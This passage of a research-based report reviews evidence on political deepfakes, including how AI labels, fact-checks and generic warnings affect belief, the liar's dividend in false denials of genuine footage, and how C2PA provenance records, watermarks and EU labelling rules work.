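| False | 1 | −0.23 | 41st |
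| Manipulated | 1 | −0.27 | 39th |
| Altered and misleading | 2 | −0.28 | 39th |
| AI-generated and misleading | 2 | −0.34 | 37th |

All the labels reduced belief, but "AI-generated" had about half the effect of "manipulated". The term describes how an image was made and leaves viewers to work out whether its claim is true. It also had no detectable effect on whether people were willing to share the post, while the other labels in the first experiment reduced sharing intentions. A plain AI label may therefore make a fake less convincing without slowing its spread.

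These effects could be smaller in an ordinary feed, since some participants said they missed the label even when they saw only one post. The experiments also used still images from 2023, all of them misleading, so they did not test how a label affects true claims.

Research on written persuasion has found even weaker effects from labels. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The message was about equally persuasive whether participants were told that an AI model wrote it, told that a human expert wrote it, or told nothing about the author.

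In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by about 13 points out of 100 with or without an AI label, although 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it. According to the article's title, people were less persuaded when the chatbot disclosed that it was trying to persuade them.

These studies are a poor guide to how well labels work on deepfakes. An argument for paying student athletes is equally strong whoever wrote it, so readers have little reason to discount it because of a label. A video of a politician taking a bribe is evidence only if it is genuine, so a label gives viewers a much better reason to change their minds. But campaigns also use synthetic video just to illustrate an argument, and labels may do little to weaken those videos. In the South African experiment with AI-generated supporters of Cape independence, a notice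 about AI made no detectable difference.

### Fact-checks afterwards

Fact-checks have had very different results. In Dan's experiment, where fake videos of scandals damaged a fictitious politician's reputation, a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it. In the experiments with videos of Pelosi and Buma, according to Petrova, a fact-check straight after the video made participants who saw it even less likely to believe that the footage was real, but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

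The best explanation is probably that the videos did harm in different ways. A fact-check changes what people believe, so it should work when a video does damage by fooling them. Participants in Dan's experiment knew nothing about the politician beforehand that might have made them doubt the scandal. Viewers of the Pelosi and Buma speeches mostly doubted them already, so there was little false belief to correct. If the damage came from a bad feeling or an association with extremists, proof that the video was fake might not remove it. This fits Simon and Altay's conclusion that fact-checks reduce false beliefs but hardly change feelings towards a candidate.

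The fact-checks may also have corrected different things. Those in the Pelosi and Buma experiments refuted the statements in the speeches point by point. That doesn't show that Pelosi never gave the speech, so a supporter might remain angry with her for what she seemed to say. A fact-check of a scandal, by contrast, clears the politician by showing that nothing happened.

This could also explain why the fact-check helped Dan's politician a lot, while recognising a deepfake did little for opinions of Chris, the stranger in Hughes and colleagues' experiments. Viewers can learn from a fact-check that a politician is innocent, which gives them something to put in place of the false story, whereas merely recognising a fake doesn't give them this information.

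Part of the contrast may be because the comparison group in the Pelosi and Buma experiments watched a genuine speech. Suppose supporters would rate Pelosi at 75 out of 100 without any video, 80 after a genuine speech and 70 after the deepfake. A fact-check that completely undid the deepfake would bring the rating back to 75. That is still 5 points below the comparison group, so half of the damage would seem to remain. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Petrova describes no recovery at all.

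None of these explanations is certain, since no experiment varied the type of fake and the type of fact-check together. The Irish researchers' follow-up adds little. It found no lasting change after a debriefing, but it had no comparison group that still believed the stories, so the damage might have faded anyway. People may also trust researchers who admit to making a fake more than they trust a newspaper's fact-checker.

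The number of viewers a correction reaches matters as much as its effect on each of them:

share of total damage removed = share of viewers reached × share of the damage removed for each of them

A warning that reaches every viewer and removes 63% of the damage does more good than a perfect fact-check that reaches half of them. Fact-checks are usually harder to get to viewers, because people who saw the fake may not see a correction published days later. But a warning is possible only if somebody identifies the fake before most people watch it.

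### What general warnings do to genuine videos

Public bodies and the media often warn people about deepfakes without identifying any particular video. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) tested such a warning in two survey experiments in 2020. In the first, about 1,400 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half a deepfake version. Some participants read a warning above the video that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

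Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, using a seven-point scale. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, but the warning did not help people tell the videos apart.

The second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip of the Republican Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew that he was a Republican, so the promise was likely to surprise them. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. The share who agreed that Romney had ever supported access to abortion fell by 14.1 percentage points, so the warning left some people with a false belief about his record.

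General warnings can cause far more mistakes than they prevent, because most political videos are not deepfakes. In the first experiment, the warning raised the share of people who thought the deepfake was fake by 11.2 percentage points. In the second, it raised suspicion of the genuine clip by 10.4 points. If 5 of every 100 videos a person watches are deepfakes, effects of this size would lead them to suspect about 0.6 more fakes and 10 more genuine videos, or roughly 18 wrong suspicions for every correct one.

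Deepfakes were still rare in 2020, and people who now see them often may react differently to a warning. Clark and Lewandowsky's results are also slightly more favourable to warnings. Their generic warning lowered guilt ratings by 1.41 points for the deepfake and 0.69 for the genuine video, but each group had only about 40 people, so the difference could be due to chance. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings altogether.

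Knowing that a fake is present does not make it easy to find. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which people watched five videos after a warning that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% correctly identified the deepfake as the only fake, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one video at random. Everyone else marked at least one genuine video as fake.

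CESS, an Oxford research centre, summarises this as 78% of people failing to detect the deepfake. That is a little too harsh, since people who suspected both the deepfake and a genuine video also counted as wrong. But the centre reasonably concludes that viewers cannot confirm a warning by looking more closely, so they have to trust whoever issued it.

Without a warning, people in the same study who watched the deepfake were no more likely to report something out of the ordinary (32.9%) than people who watched only genuine videos (34.1%). The deepfake's content was neutral, though, and an outrageous confession might have made more people suspicious.

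A specific warning does harm when it is wrong, because it makes viewers doubt a real video. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely described Carter's genuine confession as a deepfake, guilt ratings fell from 2.18 to 1.29. Marquart and co-authors ran a two-wave experiment, with 788 people in the second wave. Calling an authentic video misinformation or disinformation lowered its credibility, and the effect lasted three days, but it did not change people's views on the policy in the video.

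### How labels affect posts without them

If a platform labels some AI-generated posts, users may assume the rest are genuine. Wittenberg and colleagues call this possible side effect implied authenticity. Their experiments could not detect it, because each person saw only one post.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union news posts with images. The claims were either true or false, and the images were either AI-generated or human-made. One group saw no labels, a second saw accurate AI labels, and a third saw labels with some mistakes. The results below compare the two groups that saw labels with the one that did not.

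| Claim | Image | Effect of labels on belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-generated | Lower |
| True | AI-generated | Lower |
| False | Human-made | Higher |
| True | Human-made | No detectable change |

Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as some reassurance that it was true. They rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9%) than when it did not (82.1%).

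The researchers also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones overall:

sensitivity = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at 0. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often has a sensitivity of 0. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with no general tendency to accept or reject claims, accuracy would fall from about 59% to 58%. The drop in sensitivity was only just statistically significant, so labels may have made no overall difference, but they did not help people judge the posts as a whole.

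The higher belief in false claims with human-made images is a particular concern for politics because it could make cheapfakes more convincing. An AI label would not apply to the slowed clip of Pelosi or to old war footage with a false caption, so viewers who are used to seeing labels on synthetic video might trust such clips more. However, the experiment used still images, and the researchers avoided posts that clearly favoured the left or right, so the effect on political attacks is uncertain.

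The study does not settle whether unlabeled AI fakes also gain credibility. Participants who saw inaccurate labels were worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than those who saw accurate labels. That could simply mean a missing label provides no protection. But *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which reviews research on labels, cites evidence that labels can increase belief in misleading AI content that is not labeled.

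A small increase in belief in unlabeled fakes could outweigh the benefit of labels if most fakes go unlabeled. Suppose a label lowers belief in a fake by 0.25 standard deviations, close to Wittenberg and colleagues' average. If a platform labels 30% of fakes, average belief in fakes falls only if belief in the other 70% rises by less than about 0.11 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.25 ÷ 0.7). If it labels 90%, belief in the rest would have to rise by more than 2 standard deviations to cancel out the benefit, which is very unlikely.

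### Do campaigns pay a price for using AI?

Labels can also reduce trust in ads that don't deceive anyone. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. One version had no AI content, and the other used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Some viewers saw a notice that the ad "has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence".

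Approval of the message fell sharply when an AI notice appeared, even if the ad contained no AI content. Viewers also paid closer attention. Notices in larger type reduced trust more, while many people missed those in smaller type. People who knew more about technology were less likely to lose trust.

The consultants who commissioned the study have an interest in lighter rules, and the article gives no figures for the size of the effect. The notice's wording may explain part of the effect. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the label "manipulated" reduced belief about twice as much as "AI-generated", and the notice conveyed both ideas. A campaign would have to display the same notice whether it used AI to tidy up a candidate's voice or to invent a confession.

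People can trust an ad less without supporting its sponsor less. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) report three studies from 2024 with more than 7,600 Americans. In the first, about 72% of respondents were worried by the use of deepfakes to attack opponents, and 68% thought it violated campaign norms.

The third study tested whether people would punish a party for using AI deceptively. Its 4,451 participants were Democrats, Republicans and independents, and some read that one party's candidates had done this. Democrats and Republicans saw a greater violation of norms even when their own party was responsible, but no group's ratings of the party fell significantly. Equivalence tests, which check whether any effect is too small to matter, ruled out a substantial change in any group.

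Participants who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns became more hostile to the technology. In the second study, 38% of them supported a complete halt to AI development and use, compared with 29% of those who read nothing.

Jungherr and colleagues measured opinions of parties, and one candidate's ad may barely affect a person's view of the whole Republican Party. Ratings of the candidate might have fallen more. Participants also read short descriptions of deception instead of watching a deepfake, so the study cannot show how voters react when they learn that a video has fooled them.

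Together, the two sets of results give campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI, because a visible notice may weaken an ad, while being found out seems to do the party little harm. *Drowning in AI Slop* adds that people can engage less with posts labeled as AI, which also discourages disclosure. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used detection tools on American candidates' campaign materials. The tools identified 6.1% of the sampled images and 7.6% of the sampled text as AI-generated, and almost none of this material carried a disclosure.

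## Do deepfakes help politicians deny genuine footage?

A politician caught on camera has a reason to claim falsely that AI made the footage. In a 2019 article in the *California Law Review*, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a lie the liar's dividend. They argued that deepfakes would help people escape responsibility for things they had really said or done, because a recording would no longer settle an argument. The public only has to know that convincing fakes exist for this to happen, so teaching people about deepfakes could make the excuse more believable.

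### Two ways to cry fake

A politician can spread uncertainty by telling people that nobody can know what is real. Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, did this when he dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days." This tactic does not depend on people liking the politician, so it should work best on those without strong loyalties.

A politician who makes a rallying claim blames opponents for the accusations. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, faced recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people. He called the tapes phony, although experts had confirmed they were genuine, and accused his opponents of trying to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. This kind of claim gives supporters a reason to dismiss the evidence, so it should work mainly on them. If so, the liar's dividend would help politicians keep their supporters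 but not win back anyone else.

### False denials of real scandals

Three researchers tested both kinds of claim in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real offensive or embarrassing remark by a politician. The four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, were no longer in office or running for it, so the experiments could not affect a current race.

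Most participants read about the remark, but in two of the experiments some watched the footage. They then saw either no reply or a reply the researchers wrote in the politician's name, falsely calling the story fake or the video a deepfake. Afterwards they said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives the change in this support, in standard deviations, compared with no reply.

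| Experiment | Format of the scandal | Uncertainty claim | Rallying claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| November 2022 | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | No reliable change | 0.14 |

Politicians gained support by falsely denying scandals reported in text. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no reply from the politician disagreed that they would support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false denial. The largest increase in the average answer to any question was 0.26 points on a five-point scale, or about 6.5 points out of 100. That is roughly five times the effect of a typical 2016 campaign ad on a candidate's rating.

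Some of the people who stopped opposing the politician probably became neutral rather than supportive. The experiments also cannot show how much of the damage from a scandal the lie repaired, because every participant learned about one.

Across the text experiments, rallying claims raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. Uncertainty claims also raised support in both parties, though less among opponents. The dividend therefore looks more like persuasion than reinforcement, although the two groups started with very different levels of support. The average opponent moved from strongly disagreeing that they would support the politician to disagreeing, which is unlikely to change a vote.

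Whether people believed the lie is less clear. In the last experiment, 44% of those who saw no reply thought the politician had really made the remark, against 36% after an uncertainty claim and 35% after a rallying claim. The earlier experiments found no reliable change in belief, but participants had to say whether "the story about the politician" was true, and some may have taken that to mean the politician's version. A false denial may also help a politician without changing belief, because defying the media can make a politician look strong.

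AI may have done little to make politicians' false denials more effective, because plain denials, which long predate it, may work about as well as blaming fake news. One experiment compared the uncertainty claim with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, and with an apology. The uncertainty claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment does not rule out that plain denials have become more believable now that people expect fakes.

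A fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the gain in support, but the gain in that test was small (0.08 standard deviations) and barely distinguishable from zero.

### Why video resisted the lie

False deepfake claims failed in three of the four tests against video. The simplest explanation is that people trust what they see, but the wording of the denials may also have mattered. Calling a video a deepfake means alleging that somebody made the effort to fake it, while a politician can reject a written story just by saying it is untrue.

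The exception, the rallying claim of November 2022, has several possible explanations. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment, so the excuse may have become more familiar. The experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was high. The researchers could not tell which of these explained the result, or whether it was due to a different sample.

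All five experiments also predate generators that can create a whole scene from a written description. Viewers in 2022 had more reason to think a video was hard to fake than viewers do now.

### A German experiment where the lie worked on video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a large liar's dividend for video. In early 2024 they showed each of 182 people in Germany one of two genuine clips of American politicians slurring their words in speeches. One clip showed Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and the other showed Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk.

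Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7 and judged whether the video was technically manipulated, from 1 (not manipulated) through 4 (undecided) to 7 (manipulated).

| Politician | Invented reply | Leadership ability | Video seems manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
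| Phelan | Apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Phelan | Deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Comey | Apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |
| Comey | Deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |

Calling the video a deepfake raised leadership ratings from about 3.0 to 4.2, or about one standard deviation. It also made participants more suspicious of the footage, though those who saw Comey's claim were still close to undecided.

People who read Phelan's apology were undecided too, even though apologizing means conceding that the video is real. One reason may be that the researchers defined deepfakes before asking about the video, since general warnings about deepfakes can lower belief in genuine footage. Slurred speech is also easy to fake without AI, as the slowed clip of Nancy Pelosi showed.

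### Silence, denial and apology

The American video experiments compared a false denial with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. If the politician's response counts as evidence about the video, Bayes' rule can show how much this difference matters. The likelihood ratio is the chance of that response if the video is genuine, divided by the chance of it if the video is fake.

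Suppose a viewer thinks a damaging video is 80% likely to be genuine, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the viewer learns nothing from the politician's silence, and that no politician would apologise for a fake.

| Reply | Chance of this reply if the video is genuine | Chance of this reply if it is fake | Chance the video is genuine, after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | – | – | 80% |
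| Deepfake claim, when viewers expect half of guilty politicians to lie | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Deepfake claim, when viewers expect all guilty politicians to lie | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Apology | 50% | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the lie lowers belief in the video by 13 percentage points compared with silence, but by 33 points compared with an apology. Much of the 33-point gap exists because an honest apology raises belief in the video. In real life, silence may look like guilt, which would make lying more attractive than it appears in the table.

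The third row shows how the liar's dividend could disappear. Once viewers expect every guilty politician to call genuine footage a deepfake, they learn nothing from the claim. This also hurts innocent politicians, whose truthful denials of actual deepfakes become equally uninformative.

The German results fit the idea that apologising did much of the damage. Leadership ratings differed by 1.22 points between the two replies, and the researchers estimated that participants' belief that the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 points, about a sixth. The rest may reflect how bad it looks to admit being drunk at work. The split is only an estimate, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the beliefs.

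The apology cannot fully explain the difference between the two sets of results. When the American researchers compared an uncertainty claim with an apology for scandals described in text, the claim's advantage was only 0.10 standard deviations, about a tenth of the German gap. The type of scandal may explain some of this. An apology for an offensive remark may earn credit for remorse, but an apology for drunkenness confirms a reason to doubt the politician's competence. The German experiment also measured leadership ability, which depends directly on being sober at work, while the American ones measured willingness to vote and donate.

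The participants also differed. Most of the German sample were students, the average age was about 30, and none of them could vote for Phelan or Comey. They had few earlier impressions of either politician, so a single statement could have a large effect on their opinions. In the American experiments, participants found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and it is harder to believe a clip is fake after seeing it in the news years earlier.

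The German researchers also excluded 44 of the 226 people who finished the survey for answering carelessly. The American researchers kept inattentive participants in their main analysis, although excluding them would not have greatly changed the results.

Grohmann and colleagues prefer another explanation, that deepfakes had become so familiar by 2024 that people no longer took video as proof. This is plausible, but nobody has shown the same footage to similar people in both periods. A better test would show voters a video of a politician they know, then randomly vary whether the politician stays silent, denies it, calls it a deepfake or apologises. So far, the evidence supports a liar's dividend for written scandals, but for video it depends on one exception in the American experiments and a small German study that used videos of strangers.

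### When the accusation comes from someone else

Politicians have an obvious motive to call damaging footage fake, so people may be less likely to believe them when they do. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) tested the same accusation from a source that looked neutral. They showed Dutch adults a real video of Frans Timmermans, then a leading member of the European Commission, calling for the EU to act together on climate change.

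Some participants then read an invented fact-check. One version said the video contained inaccurate claims. The other said it was a deepfake in which the climate lobby had used AI to put words in Timmermans' mouth.

In a pretest with 108 people, the video scored 4.37 on a seven-point scale without an accusation, 3.84 after an accusation of inaccuracy and 3.78 after an accusation that it was a deepfake. In the main experiment, participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the inaccuracy accusation, but the two did similar damage. An accusation can apparently weaken real footage even when people doubt the accusation, much as a deepfake can lower opinions of a politician even when people doubt the video.

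Participants who read the fact-check three days after watching the video rated it even less credible than those who read it immediately. Part of that extra drop may be due to the passage of time, since people who never saw an accusation also found the video less credible by then.

The accusation did not change support for the EU's climate policy, but that result would be less reassuring to someone trying to expose a bribe. A single recording may be the only evidence that a politician took the money, while a policy can rest on many arguments.

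In the first survey, the accusation did the most damage among people who thought climate change was urgent. Hameleers and Marquart had expected the opposite, because motivated reasoning should make those people defend a speech they agreed with. Participants who cared less about climate change may have distrusted Timmermans from the start, so he had less credibility to lose with them. The result gives reason to doubt that false accusations only confirm what people want to hear. However, it probably overstates the power of a politician's own denial, because most people trust a fact-check more than a politician embarrassed by a video.

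### Two denials from September 2025

In early September 2025, a video spread online of someone throwing black bags out of an upstairs window of the White House. President Donald Trump told reporters that it was probably made with AI, according to Smith (2025). Newsday (2025) reports that Trump's press team had seemed to confirm the video a few hours earlier, and according to TIME's *Trump Says Viral Video Was 'Probably A.I.'*, an official said a contractor was doing "regular maintenance." Hany Farid, the digital forensics expert who had analysed the slowed Pelosi clip, told ABC News that he saw no evidence of AI, although the broadcaster had not verified the footage.

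At the same event Trump added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." A politician who says this openly leads viewers to expect false denials, which should make later denials less convincing. But the episode is poor evidence of a liar's dividend. Ordinary maintenance was hardly a scandal, and Trump's staff had already given a harmless explanation, so there was little damage to avoid.

On the same day, Trump announced that a US military strike on a boat in the Caribbean had killed 11 people, whom he called members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The US government released a video of the boat exploding. In the second denial, MercoPress' *Caracas claims video of exploding boat was AI-created* (2025) reports, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, accused the US secretary of state of using an AI-generated video. He admitted he could not be certain which tools had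 produced it, and he based the allegation on what he said was an assessment by Gemini, Google's AI model.

Reuters checked the footage with a manipulation-detection tool and found no sign of tampering, though its checks were incomplete, according to a report reproduced by Airwars. The following week, Venezuela's interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said that none of the 11 dead belonged to the gang and that the Americans had openly confessed to killing them (Baird Maritime, *Targets of US boat strike were not from narco-terrorist gang*). Venezuela's government had moved from disputing the video to disputing who the victims were.

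Politicians can claim that footage is AI-generated with almost no effort, and the claim can circulate while journalists are still checking it. The Venezuelan case also shows that a chatbot can make such a claim appear to have expert support. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* cites research concluding that large language models, the type of AI behind such chatbots, were not yet ready to detect deepfake images. These cases show that politicians try the tactic, but nobody measured whether either denial changed public opinion.

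### Sudan's leaked recording and its living dead man

Denials can fail when people already distrust the person making them. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol faced a leaked recording in which he and others voiced unpopular opinions about the 2018 revolution and leading political figures. Ardol said on X that opponents had made it with AI and that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. Later investigations found the recording was authentic.

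*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* analysed 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post. The writer rejected his explanation in 91.4% of them and accepted it in two (1.9%). Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate the overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. Others pointed to Ardol's reputation, and some said he was too unimportant to be worth faking.

By comparison, 9.4% of 106 popular comments accepted an actual deepfake of General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the army's leader, as real. The samples are small, and the most-liked comments tend to reflect what most of a politician's followers and critics already think. Some people who believed Ardol may not have commented.

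Doubt spread much further when it suited the audience. Early in Sudan's civil war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, who leads the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead. When new footage of him appeared, they said it was AI-generated, which deepfake detection contradicted. Some also claimed he had a twin or that a humanoid robot had taken his place.

In a survey by the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, 378 people had seen a video of Hemedti after the news of his supposed death. Only 52.6% of them believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure. The study attributes this partly to motivated reasoning, since some people wanted Hemedti punished and others hoped his death would end the war. Sincere uncertainty probably also played a part, because people who had heard from several politicians that he was dead had reason to doubt videos that showed him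 alive.

Unlike Ardol, Hemedti gained nothing from the false claim. Partisans also reject damaging real footage that no politician has denied, so the liar's dividend is only one reason genuine evidence can fail to persuade people.

### Doubt about the news in general

Deepfakes might also make people distrust news as a whole. Vaccari and Chadwick's *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020) reported that a political deepfake was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and that this uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media.

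Experiments on false denials have found less damage to trust. In the American experiments, neither kind of claim lowered trust in the media compared with no reply. Trust may already have been too low to fall much further, since only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no reply said they trusted the media. Compared with an apology, an uncertainty claim lowered trust by 0.12 standard deviations and a plain denial lowered it by 0.09, probably because an apology confirms what journalists reported and so raises trust in them.

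Grohmann and colleagues found no effect on trust either, even compared with an apology. Participants who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), accounting for about 4% of the variation. Distrust of the media could also have made people quicker to suspect the video. Each participant saw only one or two denials, so the studies cannot show the effect of years of denials.

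When fake videos are common, false claims that genuine footage is fake are harder to dismiss. During the 2026 war with Iran, when synthetic clips of the fighting drew very large audiences, Trump said that Iran had shown "kamikaze boats" that did not exist. Reuters had verified images, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, of explosive-laden Iranian boats appearing to attack two fuel tankers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (2026). Trump also called images of a large rally for Iran's new supreme leader "totally AI generated." Readers who knew that many clips from the war were fake had no easy way to tell which of these accusations to believe.

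A denial is much weaker when there are several independent recordings. In August 2024 Trump falsely said that AI had created a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit and that the crowd "didn't exist." CBS News' *Trump falsely claims Harris campaign used AI to fake crowd in Detroit* notes that many videos showed a similar crowd, that news agencies took their own pictures and that local reporters estimated 15,000 people were there. A leaked recording or hidden-camera video usually has no such supporting evidence, so it is easier to dismiss.

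Even ordinary footage of a public event now attracts suspicion. In March 2026 a Threads post alleged that the crowd behind Trump at a rally in Hebron, Kentucky, was AI-generated, because it did not appear on the phones held up in the audience. Payne (2026), in *Crowd Behind Trump At Kentucky Rally Was NOT AI-Generated*, explains that the phones were filming from a different angle and showed the white wall above the crowd.

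## What does the evidence imply for provenance and labelling rules?

A label can help only if someone knows that the video is synthetic. Viewers often cannot tell by looking, so engineers and lawmakers have tried to build that information into the files. For example, AI generators can mark the videos they make, and cameras can digitally sign their footage.

### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes an open standard for recording a file's history. Suppose a news photographer films a politician's speech with a camera that supports the standard. The record then builds up in steps:

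1. The camera writes a manifest, which is a list of statements about the file, such as when and where the camera recorded it. If an AI system had made the file, the manifest would state that instead.
2. The camera runs the video through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and adds the string to the manifest. Changing a single pixel would produce a different string.
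3. The camera signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private one.
4. The photographer trims the video in an editing program that supports the standard. On export, the program adds a new signed manifest with a new hash and keeps the old manifest as part of the history.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones. If everything matches, it can show an icon that opens the history.

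Altering the video afterwards breaks the match. A forger could delete the record and write a new one, but could not sign it as the news agency.

A file's provenance history can have gaps. C2PA recommends a new manifest only at significant moments such as creation or export, partly because each one needs a signature. A crop made in an unsupported program leaves no entry, though the next signature covers the file as it stands at that point. When an editor combines several clips, the finished file does not usually contain the originals, so the program checks each clip's record as it is added, and viewers have to rely on the program's report of that check.

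A valid provenance record also does not prove that the events in a video happened, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out. Someone could stage a scene, or use a signing camera to film a screen playing a deepfake. The camera would accurately record when and where it filmed the screen.

### How an invisible watermark works

A watermark puts the mark in the picture itself. In a simple version, software makes half of the pixels slightly brighter and the other half slightly darker, following a secret pattern. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change of 1 is too small to see. A detector that knows the pattern then calculates:

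score = (sum of the pixels the pattern brightens − sum of the pixels it darkens) ÷ number of pixels

The score is about 0 for an unmarked picture and about 1 for a marked one. If an unmarked picture has a million pixels and their brightness has a standard deviation of 50, its score typically differs from 0 by only 0.05 (50 ÷ √1,000,000). A score of 1 is 20 times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

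Editing a picture weakens its watermark. If compression removes nine-tenths of the pattern, the score falls to 0.1. A detector that flags scores above 0.2 would wrongly flag about one genuine picture in 30,000, but it would usually miss the compressed picture. Lowering the threshold would catch more fakes but also wrongly flag more genuine pictures. Flipping the picture from left to right moves the pixels out of line with the pattern and takes the score close to 0. Modern watermarks use more elaborate patterns that survive some of these changes, but they still involve a trade-off between missing fakes and flagging genuine pictures.

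Each kind of watermark needs its own detector. A watermark shows that a particular tool touched the file, not that the content is false. If someone uses AI to remove a passer-by from a genuine recording, the result may carry an AI mark, and a politician in the recording could cite that mark as proof that the recording is fake.

### Where the marks get lost

Anyone can strip a signed record out of a file, and a screen recording doesn't carry it over. A platform that compresses a video on upload also changes its hash. C2PA therefore combines signed records, hashes and watermarks. Software can use a watermark in the picture to find a copy of the record stored online, even after someone has removed the record from the file.

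Neither method helps with a generator that adds no marks. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) lists this among the main gaps, along with cameras that someone has tampered with and audiences who have no easy way to check. Open-weight models make this gap worse because people can download them, run them on their own computers and may be able to switch the marking off. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, asked for stronger requirements on such models while experts were still drafting the EU's code on marking.

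A mark that survives does not help viewers if the platform does not show it. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its signed record, to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, and viewers had to open the description to see it.

These losses multiply:

share of fakes that viewers see marked = share from tools that add marks × share whose marks survive × share on platforms that show them

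If the three shares were 80%, 70% and 50%, viewers would see a mark on only 28% of fakes. At about that level, a small rise in belief in unmarked fakes could cancel out the benefit. The share would be lower still for deliberate deception, because deceivers can choose a tool that leaves no mark.

### What viewers make of provenance information

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested provenance information on 595 people in the United States and Britain. It often made them trust deceptive media less, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the provenance information was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest media. They tended to confuse the reliability of the provenance information with the truth of the content.

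An incomplete provenance record may mean only that a newspaper used old editing software. Viewers who treat it as a warning will reject real footage, and general warnings about deepfakes have a similar effect.

What should viewers conclude when a clip has no record at all? C2PA's own answer to whether people should distrust such media is "Maybe." Bayes' rule shows that it depends on how common records are. If fakes never carry a valid camera record, then:

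odds that the clip is genuine, after seeing no record = odds before × share of genuine clips without a record

The table starts with a clip that a viewer thinks is 80% likely to be genuine.

| Genuine clips that carry a record | Chance the clip is genuine, given that it has none |
|---|---|
| 5% | 79% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 95% | 17% |

A missing provenance record tells viewers almost nothing while few cameras sign their footage, but it becomes strong evidence of a fake once nearly all cameras do. That would help people identify deepfakes. It would also help a politician dismiss a genuine leaked recording as fake, since the person who leaked it may have removed the record to avoid being identified.

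### The European rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. People who use these generators professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, at the latest when someone first sees it. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

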